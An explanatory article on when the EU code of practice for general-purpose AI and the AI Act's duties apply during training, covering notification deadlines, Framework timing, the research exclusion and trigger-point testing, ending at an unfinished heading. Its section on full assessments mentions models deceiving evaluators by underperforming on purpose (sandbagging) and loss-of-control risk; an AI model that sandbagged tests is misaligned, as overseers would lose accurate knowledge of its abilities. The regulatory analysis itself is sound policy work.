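# How the EU code of practice for general-purpose AI applies before release: training, research models and internal use

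## The code of practice and the law behind it

The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice is a set of voluntary commitments for companies that develop large AI models. Independent experts wrote it, and the European Commission published it on 10 July 2025 to help them comply with the AI Act (Regulation (EU) 2024/1689), the EU's binding law on AI. The code has three chapters, as the Commission explains in *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. The chapters on transparency and copyright are for all providers of general-purpose models. The Safety and Security chapter (the "safety chapter") is for the small number of companies with the most advanced models, and covers severe risks such as large-scale cyberattacks or humans losing control of a model.

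Signatories of the safety chapter undertake to manage these risks "along the entire model lifecycle", which includes development before a model reaches customers. The AI Act starts more narrowly, with duties for companies that place a model on the EU market. Suppose a company finishes training a very capable model in January, its engineers use the model every day to write code and run experiments, and the company opens it to customers in Europe in September. Which of the company's promises to the EU apply between January and September, and would any apply if it decided never to offer the model to anyone?

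### The models that the law covers

*Article 3* of the Act, which the European Commission reproduces, defines a general-purpose AI model as one that "displays significant generality", can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks, and can form part of many other systems or applications. The language models behind chatbots are a familiar example. The definition excludes models that a company uses for research, development or prototyping before placing them on the market. The law firm Steptoe reports in *EU AI Act obligations for GPAI models now applicable* that the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises companies that provide these models, uses a rough test. It looks for more than 10^23 floating-point operations (single arithmetical steps) of training and an ability to generate language, or images or video from text.

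General-purpose AI models with systemic risk (here, "systemic-risk models") are a much smaller group. A model qualifies if it is at least as capable as the leading models of the day, which the Act calls having "high-impact capabilities", or if the Commission designates it, on its own initiative or after an alert from a scientific panel. The Act presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities once its training has used more than 10^25 floating-point operations. This presumption depends only on computation, so a training run can trigger it long before anyone outside the company has access to the model.

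The definition of systemic risk is less clear on this point. The risk must be specific to high-impact capabilities and must have a significant impact on the EU market, either because of the models' reach or because of actual or foreseeable harm to health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. It must also be a risk "that can be propagated at scale across the value chain". A company could argue that a model which never leaves its servers has no real value chain. The safety chapter makes that argument harder, because its first appendix treats four risks as systemic for every signatory, and at least one of them, loss of control, can arise without any customers. The other three are chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks or accidents, cyber offence, and harmful manipulation.

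The experts who drafted the chapter assumed it would bind about 5 to 15 providers, according to their statement, which the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, reproduces in *Safety & Security Chapter*. They warned that the 10^25 threshold might soon cover hundreds of models, many of them no longer at the frontier, and urged the Commission to raise it or give companies a quick way to contest the presumption. The Commission's published explanation of the code still gave 10^25 as the threshold in July 2026.

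### Four duties under Article 55

Every provider of a general-purpose model has duties of documentation and copyright compliance under Article 53 of the Act. Article 55, which the Future of Life Institute sets out in full in *Article 55*, adds four duties for providers of systemic-risk models:

- **Evaluation.** They must test the model with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers try to provoke harmful behaviour.
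- **Risk assessment and mitigation.** They must assess and reduce systemic risks at EU level that may stem from the development, the placing on the market or the use of the model.
- **Incident reporting.** They must keep track of serious incidents and report them, with possible corrective measures, to the AI Office and, where appropriate, to national authorities without undue delay.
- **Cybersecurity.** They must adequately protect the model and its physical infrastructure.

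The word "development" in the risk assessment duty is the Act's strongest basis for rules that apply before release. The duty expressly covers risks that arise while a company is building a model. The wording of the other three duties doesn't limit them to the period after release either. But all four duties in Article 55 bind only "providers", and a company becomes a provider by placing a model on the market.

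### Placing on the market

Article 3(9) defines "placing on the market" as the *first* making available of a model on the EU market. Article 3(10) defines "making available" as supplying a model for distribution or use on that market "in the course of a commercial activity", whether for payment or free of charge. A company therefore meets the test if it sells access to Europeans or offers them a free chatbot as part of its business, but not if it supplies the model only to customers in the United States. Read literally, the definition also excludes use of a model by a company's own engineers, because the company is not supplying it to a market.

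Article 3(3) defines a provider of a general-purpose model as a person or body that develops the model, or has it developed, *and* places it on the market under its own name or trademark. Article 2 also requires placement on the market. It applies the law to those placing general-purpose models on the market in the EU, wherever they have their headquarters, as the amended text in the law firm Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows.

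Read literally, the law does not treat a company with no model on the EU market as a provider, so the company has no duties under Article 55. But most of the companies that matter here already sell an earlier model in Europe while they train the next one, which makes them providers of the earlier model. The wording does not settle whether being a provider also makes them responsible for the model still in training, or whether the duties apply to each model separately and begin only once the company markets it.

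In *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024), the European Commission took the view that a provider also places a model on the market when it builds the model into its own AI system and then makes that system available or puts it into service. The Commission pointed to an exception in recital 97 of the Act for purely internal processes that are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights, but this exception does not cover systemic-risk models. This is the Commission's reading of a recital, and the Act's operative definitions do not spell it out. Even so, a company cannot assume that in-house use of its strongest model is outside the law.

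### What signing the code does

The AI Act provides for codes of practice in Article 56, and the AI Office began work on this one in July 2024. According to the European Commission's questions and answers on the code, thirteen independent experts led three rounds of consultation with over 1,400 participants, who sent more than 1,600 written submissions and took part in 40 workshops. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Safety and Security Chapter* lists on its title page the working-group chairs Matthias Samwald, Yoshua Bengio and Marietje Schaake, and six vice-chairs. In their statement, the chairs and vice-chairs mention "difficult trade-offs" and "challenging legal constraints". They could suggest ways to meet the Act's requirements but had no power to add new ones.

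The Commission states in its questions and answers that the code "does not impose obligations" or extend existing ones. A company may decline to sign, but it must then show the Commission "alternative adequate means" of complying with the Act. A company that signs has a simpler way to show compliance, because the Commission focuses on whether it follows the code. The Commission found the code adequate for this purpose in an opinion of 1 August 2025, as CADE reported in *EU Commission endorses General-Purpose AI Code of Practice as tool for compliance* (2025).

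One of the chapter's stated objectives is to guide companies in demonstrating compliance with the Act, "while recognising that adherence to the Code does not constitute conclusive evidence of compliance". In the European Commission's *Article 53*, companies are presumed to comply if they follow a harmonised standard, which is a European technical standard adopted at the Commission's request. The code is a stopgap until such a standard appears. Article 55 follows the same scheme. Some early commentary, including CSET (2025), from a research centre at Georgetown University, said that the code's signatories would enjoy a "presumption of conformity", but the text of the law does not support this.

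EU legislators clarified the legal status of the codes in July 2026, when they amended the AI Act through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. Recital 41 of the regulation describes the codes as having "limited legal effect" and granting no presumption of conformity. The regulation also removed the Commission's power to approve codes through a binding implementing act. The Commission now publishes an assessment of their adequacy instead. The amendments did not change Article 55 or the definitions of market placement.

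The Commission's power to fine, in force since 2 August 2026, covers breaches of the Act. If a commitment on development only spells out what Article 55 already requires, a signatory that ignores it while training a model is probably breaking the law. If the commitment goes further than Article 55, then by the Commission's account of the code it cannot be an obligation, and the signatory has broken a public promise. The same sentence in the chapter could fit either case, depending on how one reads the word "provider".

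### The ten commitments

In outline, signatories of the safety chapter commit to the following:

1. **Framework:** adopt, apply and update a company-wide document (the "Framework") on how they assess and reduce systemic risk.
2. **Risk identification:** work out which systemic risks stem from the model, always including the four in the appendix.
3. **Risk analysis:** study each of those risks through model evaluations, risk modelling and estimates of probability and severity.
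4. **Risk acceptance:** set criteria for acceptable risk, and decide on that basis whether to proceed with development, release or use.
5. **Safety mitigations:** build in safeguards, such as filtering training data or training the model to refuse certain requests.
6. **Security mitigations:** protect the model and its physical infrastructure against theft, unauthorised access and unauthorised release.
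7. **Model Reports:** give the AI Office a report on each model's risks and safeguards when placing it on the market, and keep it up to date.
8. **Responsibility:** assign responsibility for systemic risk across the organisation, with adequate resources and a healthy risk culture.
9. **Serious incidents:** track, document and report serious incidents.
10. **Documentation:** keep records of how they carry out the chapter, and publish summaries where managing the risks requires it.

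These commitments start to apply at different times. Those on safety mitigations, security and serious incidents expressly apply throughout the model lifecycle, as does the continuous risk assessment that is part of the Framework commitment. Under the commitment on risk acceptance, a signatory may have to stop development, among other activities. The deadline for the Model Report is tied to placing the model on the market, so it never arrives for a company that doesn't market the model. Risk identification and analysis have no separate timetable because they are steps in a full assessment, which a signatory must carry out at least before placing the model on the market, and possibly earlier if lighter tests give cause for concern.

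### How to read the chapter

The chapter opens with ten recitals, lettered (a) to (j), in which signatories "recognise" certain principles. The commitments follow, each with measures that set out in detail what signatories "will" do. Recital (a) contains the fullest statement that risk management covers development both before and after market placement. On its own, that statement is a principle rather than a promise, but it has practical force because the measures and several commitments repeat its language.

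The appendices take effect through the measures that refer to them. For example, a signatory must consider the four risks listed in Appendix 1 because Measure 2.1 incorporates that part of the appendix. The lighter tests during training need not meet the Appendix 3 standards for evaluations, because Measure 1.2 expressly exempts them. The diagrams, including a timeline of risk assessment over a model's life, are only illustrations, and the text of the commitments and measures takes precedence over them. Under each commitment's heading, the drafters cited the provisions of the Act it is based on. They cited Article 55(1) for all ten, which is consistent with the Commission's position that the code explains the law without adding to it.

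Where the wording is unclear, recital (i) points towards the broader protection. In it, signatories recognise that every commitment and measure should be read in light of the aim of assessing and reducing systemic risks. They also accept that such "purposive interpretation", reading a rule by its aim as well as its letter, is particularly important because AI develops so fast. This gives the company in the example a reason not to read "development" as meaning only the last weeks before a launch. Recital (c) points slightly the other way, since the degree of scrutiny should be proportionate to the risks at each point in the lifecycle.

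The glossary sets a firmer limit on interpreting the chapter by its purpose. It opens with the rule that where the chapter refers to a term defined in Article 3 of the Act, the Act's definition prevails over any competing interpretation. The glossary's own definitions govern only terms that the Act does not define. Samwald and colleagues define "model", for example, as "a general-purpose AI model with systemic risk", which brings into every commitment the Act's definition of a general-purpose model, including its exclusion for research and development. "Placing on the market" also has its statutory meaning throughout. A signatory or regulator therefore cannot use recital (i) to stretch either term.

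Article 3 does not define the "use" of a model, so the glossary's definition applies: "use of the model by the Signatory or other actors". This includes in-house use. When signatories promise to proceed with the use of a model only if its risks are acceptable, the promise therefore covers use by their own engineers as well as their customers. It still applies only to something that counts as a "model" under the Act.

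Most of the early duties depend on the words "lifecycle" and "development", but neither the glossary nor Article 3 defines them. Recital (i) partly addresses this, because signatories agree in it to read the chapter in accordance with AI Office guidance on the Act. Under the Commission's guidelines of July 2025, quoted by PPC Land in *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice*, the lifecycle begins at the start of the large pre-training run, the long first stage of training.

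## When a model's duties begin

### The start of the lifecycle

In the large pre-training run, a developer trains a model on a huge amount of data to build its general capabilities. According to the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), smaller experimental runs may come before it, and fine-tuning, further training to specialise or improve the model, may follow. If the lifecycle starts with the large run, it does not include the earlier experiments, planning, purchase of computing time or data collection.

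The Commission treats all later development by the provider, or on its behalf, as part of the same model's lifecycle. A company that pre-trains a model in January, fine-tunes it in March and releases three versions by December has one model with one lifecycle, and giving a later version a new name does not start a new one. The Commission acknowledges that the boundaries of a model are hard to draw, because developers merge the weights (the learned numbers) of several models or train one model on the outputs of another (distillation). It therefore chose a broad meaning of "model".

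The idea that duties apply throughout a model's lifecycle comes from two recitals of the AI Act. Under recital 114, providers of systemic-risk models should take appropriate measures along the model's entire lifecycle. Under recital 115, they should also provide cybersecurity over that whole period, "if appropriate". Recital (a) of the code's safety chapter repeats the wording of recital 114.

The European Commission's guidelines also set out what the lifecycle means for each duty. Companies must draw up technical documentation under Article 53 for each model "placed on the market". They must assess and mitigate systemic risk under Article 55 continuously "for each model throughout its entire lifecycle", combining ongoing measures with more thorough ones at regular intervals and before key decisions. Only the sentence on documentation is limited to marketed models. That may be an accident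 of drafting, since Article 55 binds only providers anyway, but it helps the argument that the risk duties start before a model is marketed. The guidelines do not bind companies, and only the Court of Justice of the EU can interpret the Act with authority, but the Commission will base its enforcement on the guidelines.

### Notice to the Commission

On the first day of pre-training, a model has used almost no computation and can do very little. Its lifecycle has begun, but it is still far below the threshold of 10^25 floating-point operations and is not yet a systemic-risk model.

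The provider may have to notify the European Commission before that point. *Article 52*, in the Commission's text as consolidated in July 2026, requires it to do so "without delay and in any event within two weeks" after the model meets the condition or "it becomes known that it will be met".

A provider can usually tell before a large training run ends whether the model will cross the threshold, because training takes considerable planning and companies allocate computing resources in advance (Recital 112 of the Act). The European Commission therefore concludes that a provider should estimate the total computation before it starts the run. If the estimate is above 10^25, the provider should notify the Commission within two weeks. Otherwise, it should track its actual and expected use of computation throughout the lifecycle, and notify the Commission if either exceeds the threshold.

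The notice must give the estimate to two significant figures and explain how the company arrived at it. The Commission accepts an error of up to 30% of the reported figure. A run that a company estimates at 9×10^24 operations could therefore use as many as 1.17×10^25, so a run planned to stay just under the threshold could still cross it.

What the company counts also affects the date. The general rule is to include all computation that contributes to the model's capabilities:

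- **Included:** pre-training, fine-tuning, and the generation of training data that is not publicly accessible. If a company generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10, it counts the computation for all 100. It also counts the training of any existing weights that it merges into the model.
- **Not included:** safety tests and other evaluations, exploratory research that only taught the staff something, failed data experiments, and the training of auxiliary models that score the main model's answers. A company that distils a large model into a smaller one need not count the training of the large one.

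The exclusion for distillation can keep a capable model under the threshold. A company might use 10^26 operations to train a parent model and then distil it into a product whose own count stays well below 10^25. The parent would have crossed the threshold during training, but the Act may not apply to it if the company never offers it to anyone.

If a company fails to notify the European Commission, the Commission can designate the model on its own initiative and may fine the company. In that case, the Commission treats the duties as having begun when the model met the condition, so failing to notify does not delay them.

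### Deadlines for the Framework

Under Measure 1.1 of the code's safety chapter, a signatory must also have confirmed its Framework no later than four weeks after notifying the Commission or two weeks before placing the model on the market, whichever is earlier. The signatory then has five business days to give the AI Office an unredacted copy.

These deadlines matter mainly for a company's first systemic-risk model. A signatory that already has a Framework has met both deadlines before its next training run begins, but it must still keep the Framework up to date. The code requires a review every 12 months, starting from market placement, or sooner if the signatory has reasonable grounds to believe that the Framework's adequacy has been or will be undermined. Examples include a model that is likely to develop materially changed capabilities, and a material change in how the company develops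 models, if it is reasonably foreseeable that the change will make the risks of at least one model unacceptable. An ambitious new training run could therefore call for a review before it starts.

### A worked timeline

Suppose that a company new to the code trains a model on 50,000 chips, each sustaining 4×10^14 operations per second, and plans to use 5×10^25 operations in total. The arithmetic is as follows:

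- Speed of the whole cluster: 50,000 × 4×10^14 = 2×10^19 operations per second.
- Time to reach the threshold: 10^25 ÷ (2×10^19) = 500,000 seconds, or about 5.8 days.
- Time to finish the run: 5×10^25 ÷ (2×10^19) = 2,500,000 seconds, or about 28.9 days.

The model crosses the threshold on day 6 and finishes pre-training on day 29. If the two weeks start when it crosses, notice is due by about day 20 and the Framework by about day 48, almost three weeks after pre-training ends. If the company knew from its plans that the model would cross, both are due earlier. The table assumes that the company gives notice on the last permitted day and that release is still some months away.

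| When the company knew | Notice due | First Framework due | State of pre-training when the Framework is due |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the crossing (day 5.8) | Day 20 | Day 48 | Finished 19 days earlier |
| On the day the run started | Day 14 | Day 42 | Finished 13 days earlier |
| 30 days before the start | 16 days before the start | Day 12 | About two-fifths complete |
| 60 days before the start | 46 days before the start | 18 days before the start | Not yet begun |

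The company in this example could hardly rely on the top row. Its planned total is five times the threshold, and even if it had overestimated by the full 30%, the run would still use 3.5×10^25 operations. The Commission would say the company knew from its plans that the run would cross the threshold. But neither Article 52 nor the guidelines specify when a plan counts as knowledge. It could be the day the board approves the budget, the day the company signs for the chips, or the day an engineer writes down the estimate. Since the Commission expects the estimate before the run starts, the latest date a company could comfortably defend is the first day of training.

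Even on that date, a new signatory could complete pre-training before its Framework was due. The Framework would be due by the first day of training only if the company had known at least 42 days earlier. The Framework defines the trigger points for lighter tests during training, so a company without one has promised to test throughout the lifecycle but may not yet have decided when.

Counting from when the threshold is crossed makes more sense for a company that did not expect to cross it. On the same cluster, a pre-training run of 9×10^24 operations ends after 5.2 days, below the threshold of 10^25. Months of further training could then take the total past the threshold, and the duty to notify would arise when the company crossed it or first saw that it would.

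The two-week rule, which ties the deadline to release, matters only when a company plans to release its model quickly. If the Framework is due on day 48 under the four-week rule, the two-week rule makes it due earlier only if the release is before day 62. A company that planned to launch on day 55 would need its Framework by day 41.

These periods run in calendar time, while training gets faster with more chips. A cluster ten times larger would cross the threshold in about 14 hours and finish the same run in under three days, within the two weeks allowed for notice. The four-week period runs from the actual notice, so a company that notifies early also has to finish its Framework early. This gives companies a small incentive to wait, although the words "without delay" mean that they should not treat the two weeks as a grace period.

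### The exclusion for research and development

The timeline depends on the Act applying to a model in training, which appears to conflict with Article 2(8). In the wording reproduced by the law firm activemind.legal, the Act "does not apply to any research, testing or development activity" regarding AI systems or models before they are placed on the market or, in the case of systems, first supplied for use. Recital 97 also supports this reading, because it states that the obligations for providers should apply once the models are on the market. So does the research exclusion in the definition of a general-purpose model.

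Training a commercial model is "development activity" in ordinary English. Recital 25, as quoted by artificialintelligenceact.eu, extends the exclusion in Article 2(8) to "product-oriented research, testing and development activity", so the exclusion covers more than academic science. Under the same recital, the duty to comply still applies once an AI system that results from such work reaches the market. This provision mentions only systems, but nothing suggests that legislators wanted to treat models more leniently.

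Pistillo (2026), in *Internal deployment in the AI Act*, a chapter of a legal commentary, reads the exclusion in Article 2(8) as covering the time before any deployment, whether to customers or to the company's own staff. He finds it unclear which activities the exclusion covers. Development typically has three stages: experimentation and planning, pre-training, and post-training, which includes fine-tuning and safety training. Depending on the interpretation, the exclusion could cover all three or only some of them.

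The word "any" in Article 2(8) makes it hard to read the provision as covering only experimentation and planning. That reading would remove the conflict, because Article 2(8) would stop applying roughly where the Commission's lifecycle starts. But Article 2(8) does not distinguish a small experimental run from a large one. The line at the large pre-training run comes from the Commission's guidelines, not the Act.

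The Commission had taken a position on the problem before it published either the guidelines or the code. LexisNexis' *EU AI Act* (April 2025), a summary for lawyers, contrasts the exclusion with a Commission question-and-answer paper, which recognised that some duties relate "implicitly or explicitly" to the development stage. These duties include notifying the regulator when a company expects a model to cross the threshold, documenting training and testing, and mitigating sources of systemic risk.

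### Duties during training or conditions for release

There are two main ways to reconcile these texts. On one reading, the duties bind the company while it trains the model. The Commission could object in the second week of pre-training to poor security or a missing risk assessment, even if the company never placed the model on the market. On the other reading, the duties bind the company only when it places the model on the market, but it must then be able to show that it managed the risks properly from the start of the lifecycle. The regulator would check the company's conduct during training only after that point.

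The case for duties during training is strongest for the duty to notify. Article 52 sets a deadline that can expire before the model has met the threshold, let alone reached a customer. If the duty began only on release, many companies would be in breach the day it took effect, and the words "will be met" would have very little effect. The Act's lawmakers must have expected companies to notify during development, and the specific rule in Article 52 should prevail over the general exclusion in Article 2(8).

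The argument does not automatically extend to the duties in Article 55. A company can notify the Commission of a model in March without having to evaluate or secure it under EU law until it goes on sale in September. Article 55 does mention risks that stem from development, but a company could assess those risks shortly before release and still comply with the article's wording. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models* describes the obligations more broadly: once a model qualifies as general-purpose, those covering its whole lifecycle apply from the start of pre-training. That is a fair account of the Commission's position, but it does not address Article 2(8).

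A company that notifies the European Commission of a model may contest its classification by arguing that the model, exceptionally, presents no systemic risk. The Commission expects evidence such as actual or forecast benchmark results, and does not accept planned safeguards as a reason to exclude a model. If it rejects the arguments, the provider is subject to the obligations "from the moment the model meets the compute threshold", according to the Commission's questions and answers on the guidelines.

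Suppose the company in the worked example sends its arguments with its notice on day 14, the Commission rejects them on day 60, and the company plans to release the model on day 120. The obligations would date from day 5.8. If they bind during training, by day 60 the company should have been assessing and reducing risks for 54 days, and the Commission could raise any failure to do so immediately. If they are conditions for release, the rejection has no immediate effect, and gaps in the record from day 5.8 onwards become a legal problem only on day 120.

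The Commission's wording fits the first of these outcomes better. It states in the guidelines that presenting arguments "does not suspend providers' obligations", and an obligation can be suspended only if it already applies. Because notice is usually due before release, the accompanying arguments will usually concern a model still in development. Similarly, if the Commission accepts the arguments, the provider is free of the obligations from the moment it hears of the decision, so they must have applied until then.

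Other evidence, some of it in the same documents, suggests that the duties begin only when a model is placed on the market. The European Commission's questions and answers state that companies must comply "if they are providers placing such a model on the Union market". The rules on failed arguments use the word "providers" throughout, and they would also make sense for a model already on the market that crossed the threshold through later training. The AI Office "encourages" informal cooperation during training, which suggests that it does not believe it can require cooperation at that stage.

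The guidance for companies that were training models when the rules took effect on 2 August 2025 suggests a middle position. The European Commission expected them to notify it within two weeks if they had trained, were training or were planning to train a systemic-risk model "with a view to placing" it on the market after that date. Under this approach, duties apply during training if the developer intends to place the model on the EU market. This explains how the Commission can call a company a "provider" before it has a product. But the Act's definition of a provider does not include intention, and a company can change its mind or claim to be undecided.

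Neither side can win the argument with recitals. Pistillo cites a line of Court of Justice decisions for the principle that a recital cannot override the articles of a law. That weakens the recital companies would rely on (97) as much as the one the Commission relies on (114). The dispute therefore depends on the articles. Article 52 gives the Commission a firm basis for requiring notice during training. On the risk and security duties, the word "development" in Article 55 and the Commission's own guidelines support its position, but the plain words of Article 2(8) and the definition of a provider count against it. A court could well decide that those duties become enforceable only on release.

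The choice between the readings makes less difference than it seems for a company that brings its model to the EU market. The company needs a sound record on the day of release either way, and some parts of that record are hard to create later. It cannot test a version of the model that it has overwritten, or secure weights that someone has already copied. The Commission accepted a similar limit for models on the market before August 2025. Their providers do not have to retrain them where they cannot redo past steps.

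The readings lead to different results when something goes wrong before release, or when there is no release. Thieves might copy the weights on day 25, for example, and the company might then cancel the model. The company may have broken the law if the duties bind during training, but if they are conditions for release, they never applied, because the model was never released. The same is true of a model that the company decides to sell only outside the EU.

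This affects when a signatory's Framework is due. The four-week period starts with a notice under Article 52, so a company that wrongly holds back its notice also delays its Framework. The deadline of two weeks before market placement does not depend on the notice and applies on either reading, but it sets no date for a company that does not plan to release the model.

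## Risk tests during training

Signatories of the code have promised in Measure 1.2 of its safety chapter to test their models during training, whether or not the AI Act binds them at that stage. The measure provides for lighter tests throughout a model's lifecycle and at least one full assessment before the company places the model on the market.

### Lighter tests at trigger points

Samwald and colleagues use the term "lighter-touch model evaluations" for tests that need not meet the quality standards in Appendix 3. They do not define the term but give automated evaluations as an example. A company might, for instance, ask the model 500 questions about virology or hacking and have a computer score the answers within hours.

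The process works as follows:

1. In its Framework, the signatory describes and justifies its trigger points and how it will use them.
2. At each trigger point, it runs lighter tests.
3. It considers the results together with what it knows about serious incidents and, once the model is on the market, what it learns from monitoring the model.
4. Depending on what it finds, it broadens or deepens the assessment, or carries out a full one.
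5. It puts safeguards in place that take the findings into account.

Measure 1.2 lists six possible bases for a trigger point. The examples here are illustrations:

- **Time:** every four weeks.
- **Training compute:** each time the total computation doubles.
- **Development stage:** at the end of pre-training or of a round of fine-tuning.
- **User access:** before more people, inside or outside the company, can use the model.
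- **Inference compute:** before the company lets the model use much more computing power to work out each answer.
- **Affordances:** before the model gains new means of acting, such as internet access or the ability to run code.

A signatory may use one of these bases, several of them, or another of its own. Each basis detects a different kind of change. If a company counts only training compute, connecting the model to the internet won't trigger a test, because it requires no training.

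The chapter does not specify what result should lead to a deeper assessment. Suppose a model solves 5 of 40 hacking exercises at one trigger point and 15 at the next. The company could add harder exercises, extend the tests to other risks, or begin a full assessment. It would struggle to justify doing nothing, because signatories have promised to assess risk continuously, partly by stepping up the assessment in response to results. But the company decides how large an increase calls for a deeper assessment. The Framework must describe how the company uses its trigger points, so the AI Office can check the company's conduct against that description, but the chapter doesn't expressly require a numerical threshold.

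### What the full assessment adds

In a full assessment, the signatory identifies the model's systemic risks, analyses them and judges whether they are acceptable. If they are not, it adds safeguards and starts again. The tests it runs as part of the analysis must meet the standards in Appendix 3:

- **Rigour.** The results must be accurate for the test setting and a good guide to how the model behaves outside it, and other researchers must be able to reproduce them.
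- **Elicitation.** Testers must try to bring out everything the model can do, for example by fine-tuning it, improving the prompts or giving it tools and more computing power. They must at least match the efforts of the malicious users they are worried about, and the tools the model is likely to have in practice. They must also minimise the risk that the model deceives them, for example by underperforming on purpose ("sandbagging").
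- **Safeguards.** To the extent that the company relies on particular safeguards, testers must check how well these withstand attempts to get around them.
- **Teams and resources.** Teams need technical skill and knowledge of the risk, such as a relevant PhD or three years' work in the field. They also need enough staff, computing power and access, including to the version of the model with the fewest safeguards. The appendix gives at least 20 business days as adequate time for most risks and methods.
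- **Outside evaluators.** Qualified evaluators who are independent of the company must also test the model.

The rule on outside evaluators has two exceptions. A company does not need them if its model is "similarly safe or safer" compared with one that has already been through the process or that was on the market before the chapter came out. It also does not need them if it cannot find qualified ones despite an early search, such as a public call open for 20 business days, but it must allow for the extra uncertainty when it judges the risks. To show that a model is similarly safe, a company can use lightweight benchmarks, but it must run them under the rules for full assessments. Scores from a lighter test during training would be enough only if the test met those rules.

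The elicitation standard probably affects the results most. A model might solve 15 of 40 exercises when a script simply prompts it, and 30 after a skilled team has spent two weeks fine-tuning it and building tools for it. A lighter test could record only the lower figure. But 20 business days is four weeks, almost as long as the 29-day pre-training run in the earlier example. If the company had to meet the full standard at every trigger point, it would have to keep stopping the run or accept results for a much earlier version of the model.

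A signatory must repeat the full assessment whenever its Model Report needs an update, either because the case for accepting the risks has weakened or because a six-monthly update is due. Further post-training, new tools or more inference compute can be grounds for an update if they materially change the model. But a model that has never been on the market normally has no Model Report to update. Giving a released model powerful new tools may therefore require a full assessment, while giving the same tools to an unreleased model may require only the lighter tests in the company's own schedule. The company must still do a full assessment before releasing that model, and can reuse any earlier work that is still appropriate.

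### Two schedules for the same run

The training run from the earlier example uses 5×10^25 operations for pre-training over 28.9 days, and the model is released on day 120. This example also assumes that the company already has a Framework and that post-training adds another 5×10^24 operations. The table shows a sparse and a dense schedule. The full assessment starts on day 92, which leaves 20 business days before release.

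| Day | What happens | Sparse schedule | Dense schedule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.8 | Training reaches 10^25 operations | No test | Lighter test |
| 11.6 | Training reaches 2×10^25 | No test | Lighter test |
| 23.1 | Training reaches 4×10^25 | No test | Lighter test |
| 28.9 | Pre-training ends at 5×10^25 | Lighter test | Lighter test |
| 45 | First round of fine-tuning ends | No test | Lighter test |
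| 60 | Model gains internet access and can run code | No test | Lighter test beforehand |
| 75 | All staff gain access | No test | Lighter test beforehand |
| 85 | Post-training ends | Lighter test | Lighter test |
| 92 | Final checks begin | Full assessment | Full assessment |

Under the sparse schedule, a dangerous ability that appears on day 7 could go unnoticed for 22 days, and one that appears during the first round of fine-tuning could go unnoticed from day 45 to day 85. By day 85, the model would have had internet access for 25 days, and the whole staff would have been using it for ten. The full assessment should still find the ability before customers get the model. The danger is what could happen before that assessment, such as theft of the model, harmful actions by the model itself, or misuse by an employee.

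The dense schedule leaves shorter gaps between tests, but eight weak tests can all miss the same thing. A model that has just finished pre-training can't yet follow instructions reliably, so the first four tests may understate its abilities. Automated tests are also a poor measure of how much the model would help a human attacker, and studies with human participants measure this better. Neither schedule triggers a test when inference compute increases. If engineers let the model work ten times longer on each problem from day 80, the test on day 85 would show the effect only if the testers allowed the same extra time.

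A schedule that looks dense can also leave a long gap at the end. Suppose the company tested only at 10^25 operations and at each doubling after that, which would put tests on days 5.8, 11.6 and 23.1. The next test would be due at 8×10^25, but the whole run uses only 5.5×10^25, so there would be no further test for 69 days. The model would gain all its abilities from post-training and tools during that gap.

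Both schedules in the table could comply with Measure 1.2, which sets no minimum number of tests or maximum interval between them, but the one with fewer tests would be harder to defend. Trigger points must be "appropriate", which the glossary defines as suitable and necessary for assessing or reducing systemic risk. The company must justify them in its Framework, which must also be state of the art, defined in the glossary as going beyond best practice. If other leading developers test at every stage of post-training, a company that tests twice in four months may fall short of that standard.

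Under the principle of proportionality, two lighter tests may be enough for a model that is unlikely to be more capable than those already on the market. If a company is training its most capable model yet, the AI Office would have a good case that two tests are too few, but it would have to rely on general words such as "appropriate" and "continuously". The example *Safety and Security Framework* (2025) from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, goes further than the chapter requires. It sets trigger points for full evaluations as well as lighter ones, during both development and deployment.

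### What earlier drafts required

Earlier drafts were more specific about testing during training. The European Commission's *First Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024) had a separate measure on the "risk assessment lifecycle". It gave little detail but required continuous assessment and "best-in-class" evaluation practices across the lifecycle, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Published first draft of General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024). The drafters planned to add key performance indicators and suggested "if-then" rules that would require certain safeguards for models with certain capabilities.

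The European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), released in March 2025, dropped the indicators, mainly because companies could meet the letter of a target while missing its purpose. One indicator had counted the engineering hours a company spent on elicitation, which the drafters came to see as unsuitable for many providers and insufficient anyway. The draft also replaced a fixed six-month cycle of re-evaluation with more flexible triggers, to avoid unnecessary work.

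Even so, the third draft devoted a whole commitment to assessing risks "including during model development". The final chapter moved what remained of it into the Framework commitment:

| | Third draft, March 2025 | Final chapter, July 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Start of assessment | While planning the training, and at most four weeks after notifying the AI Office | Along the entire lifecycle, with no mention of planning |
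| Choice of test points | Before training starts | In the Framework, which the company can update |
| Suggested compute interval | Every two- to four-fold increase | None |
| Looking ahead | At each test point, check whether the model could outgrow its safeguards before the next | No such check at trigger points |
| Pausing | Procedures to detect changes in risk that warrant a pause for further assessment | Deeper or full assessment, with no mention of a pause in Measure 1.2 |
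| Elicitation | State of the art in all evaluations | Lighter tests exempt |
| Risk information for the AI Office on the model in training | Within four weeks of notification | No separate report before the Model Report |

The third draft's compute interval used "effective compute", which also accounts for improvements in training methods. The drafters had added other ways to set milestones, such as development stages and test scores, so that the code would keep up with technical change. The final list adds inference compute and no longer mentions test scores, though a company could still use them.

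The loss of the look-ahead check matters more. In the example run, the company would have had to ask on day 11.6 whether the model could, by day 23.1, reach a risk tier for which the company lacked adequate safeguards. If so, it would have had to get those safeguards ready first. Under the final chapter, signatories must still estimate when their models will reach higher risk tiers and act on risks that will foreseeably soon become unacceptable, but they no longer have to make this check at set points during training. The old rule was limited too, because some safeguards, particularly for security, can take up to a year to put in place, as the drafters noted. A company with 11 days' warning might have had little choice but to pause.

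Under the third draft of the code, a company had to choose and document its test points before it knew how training would go. A signatory can now change them during a run, as long as it records the reasons in a changelog, sends the AI Office the new Framework and can still justify the schedule. This flexibility helps a company that discovers a new risk, but it also helps one that wants to skip an inconvenient test.

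### The early report that companies opposed

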